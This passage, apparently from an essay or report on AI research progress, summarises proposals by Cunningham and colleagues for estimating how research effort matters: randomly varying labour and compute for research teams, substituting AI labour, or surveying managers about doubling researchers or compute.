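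Laboratories could estimate the role of effort without training a new model each time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the amount of labour and experimental compute that research teams receive, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. The cheapest option is a survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
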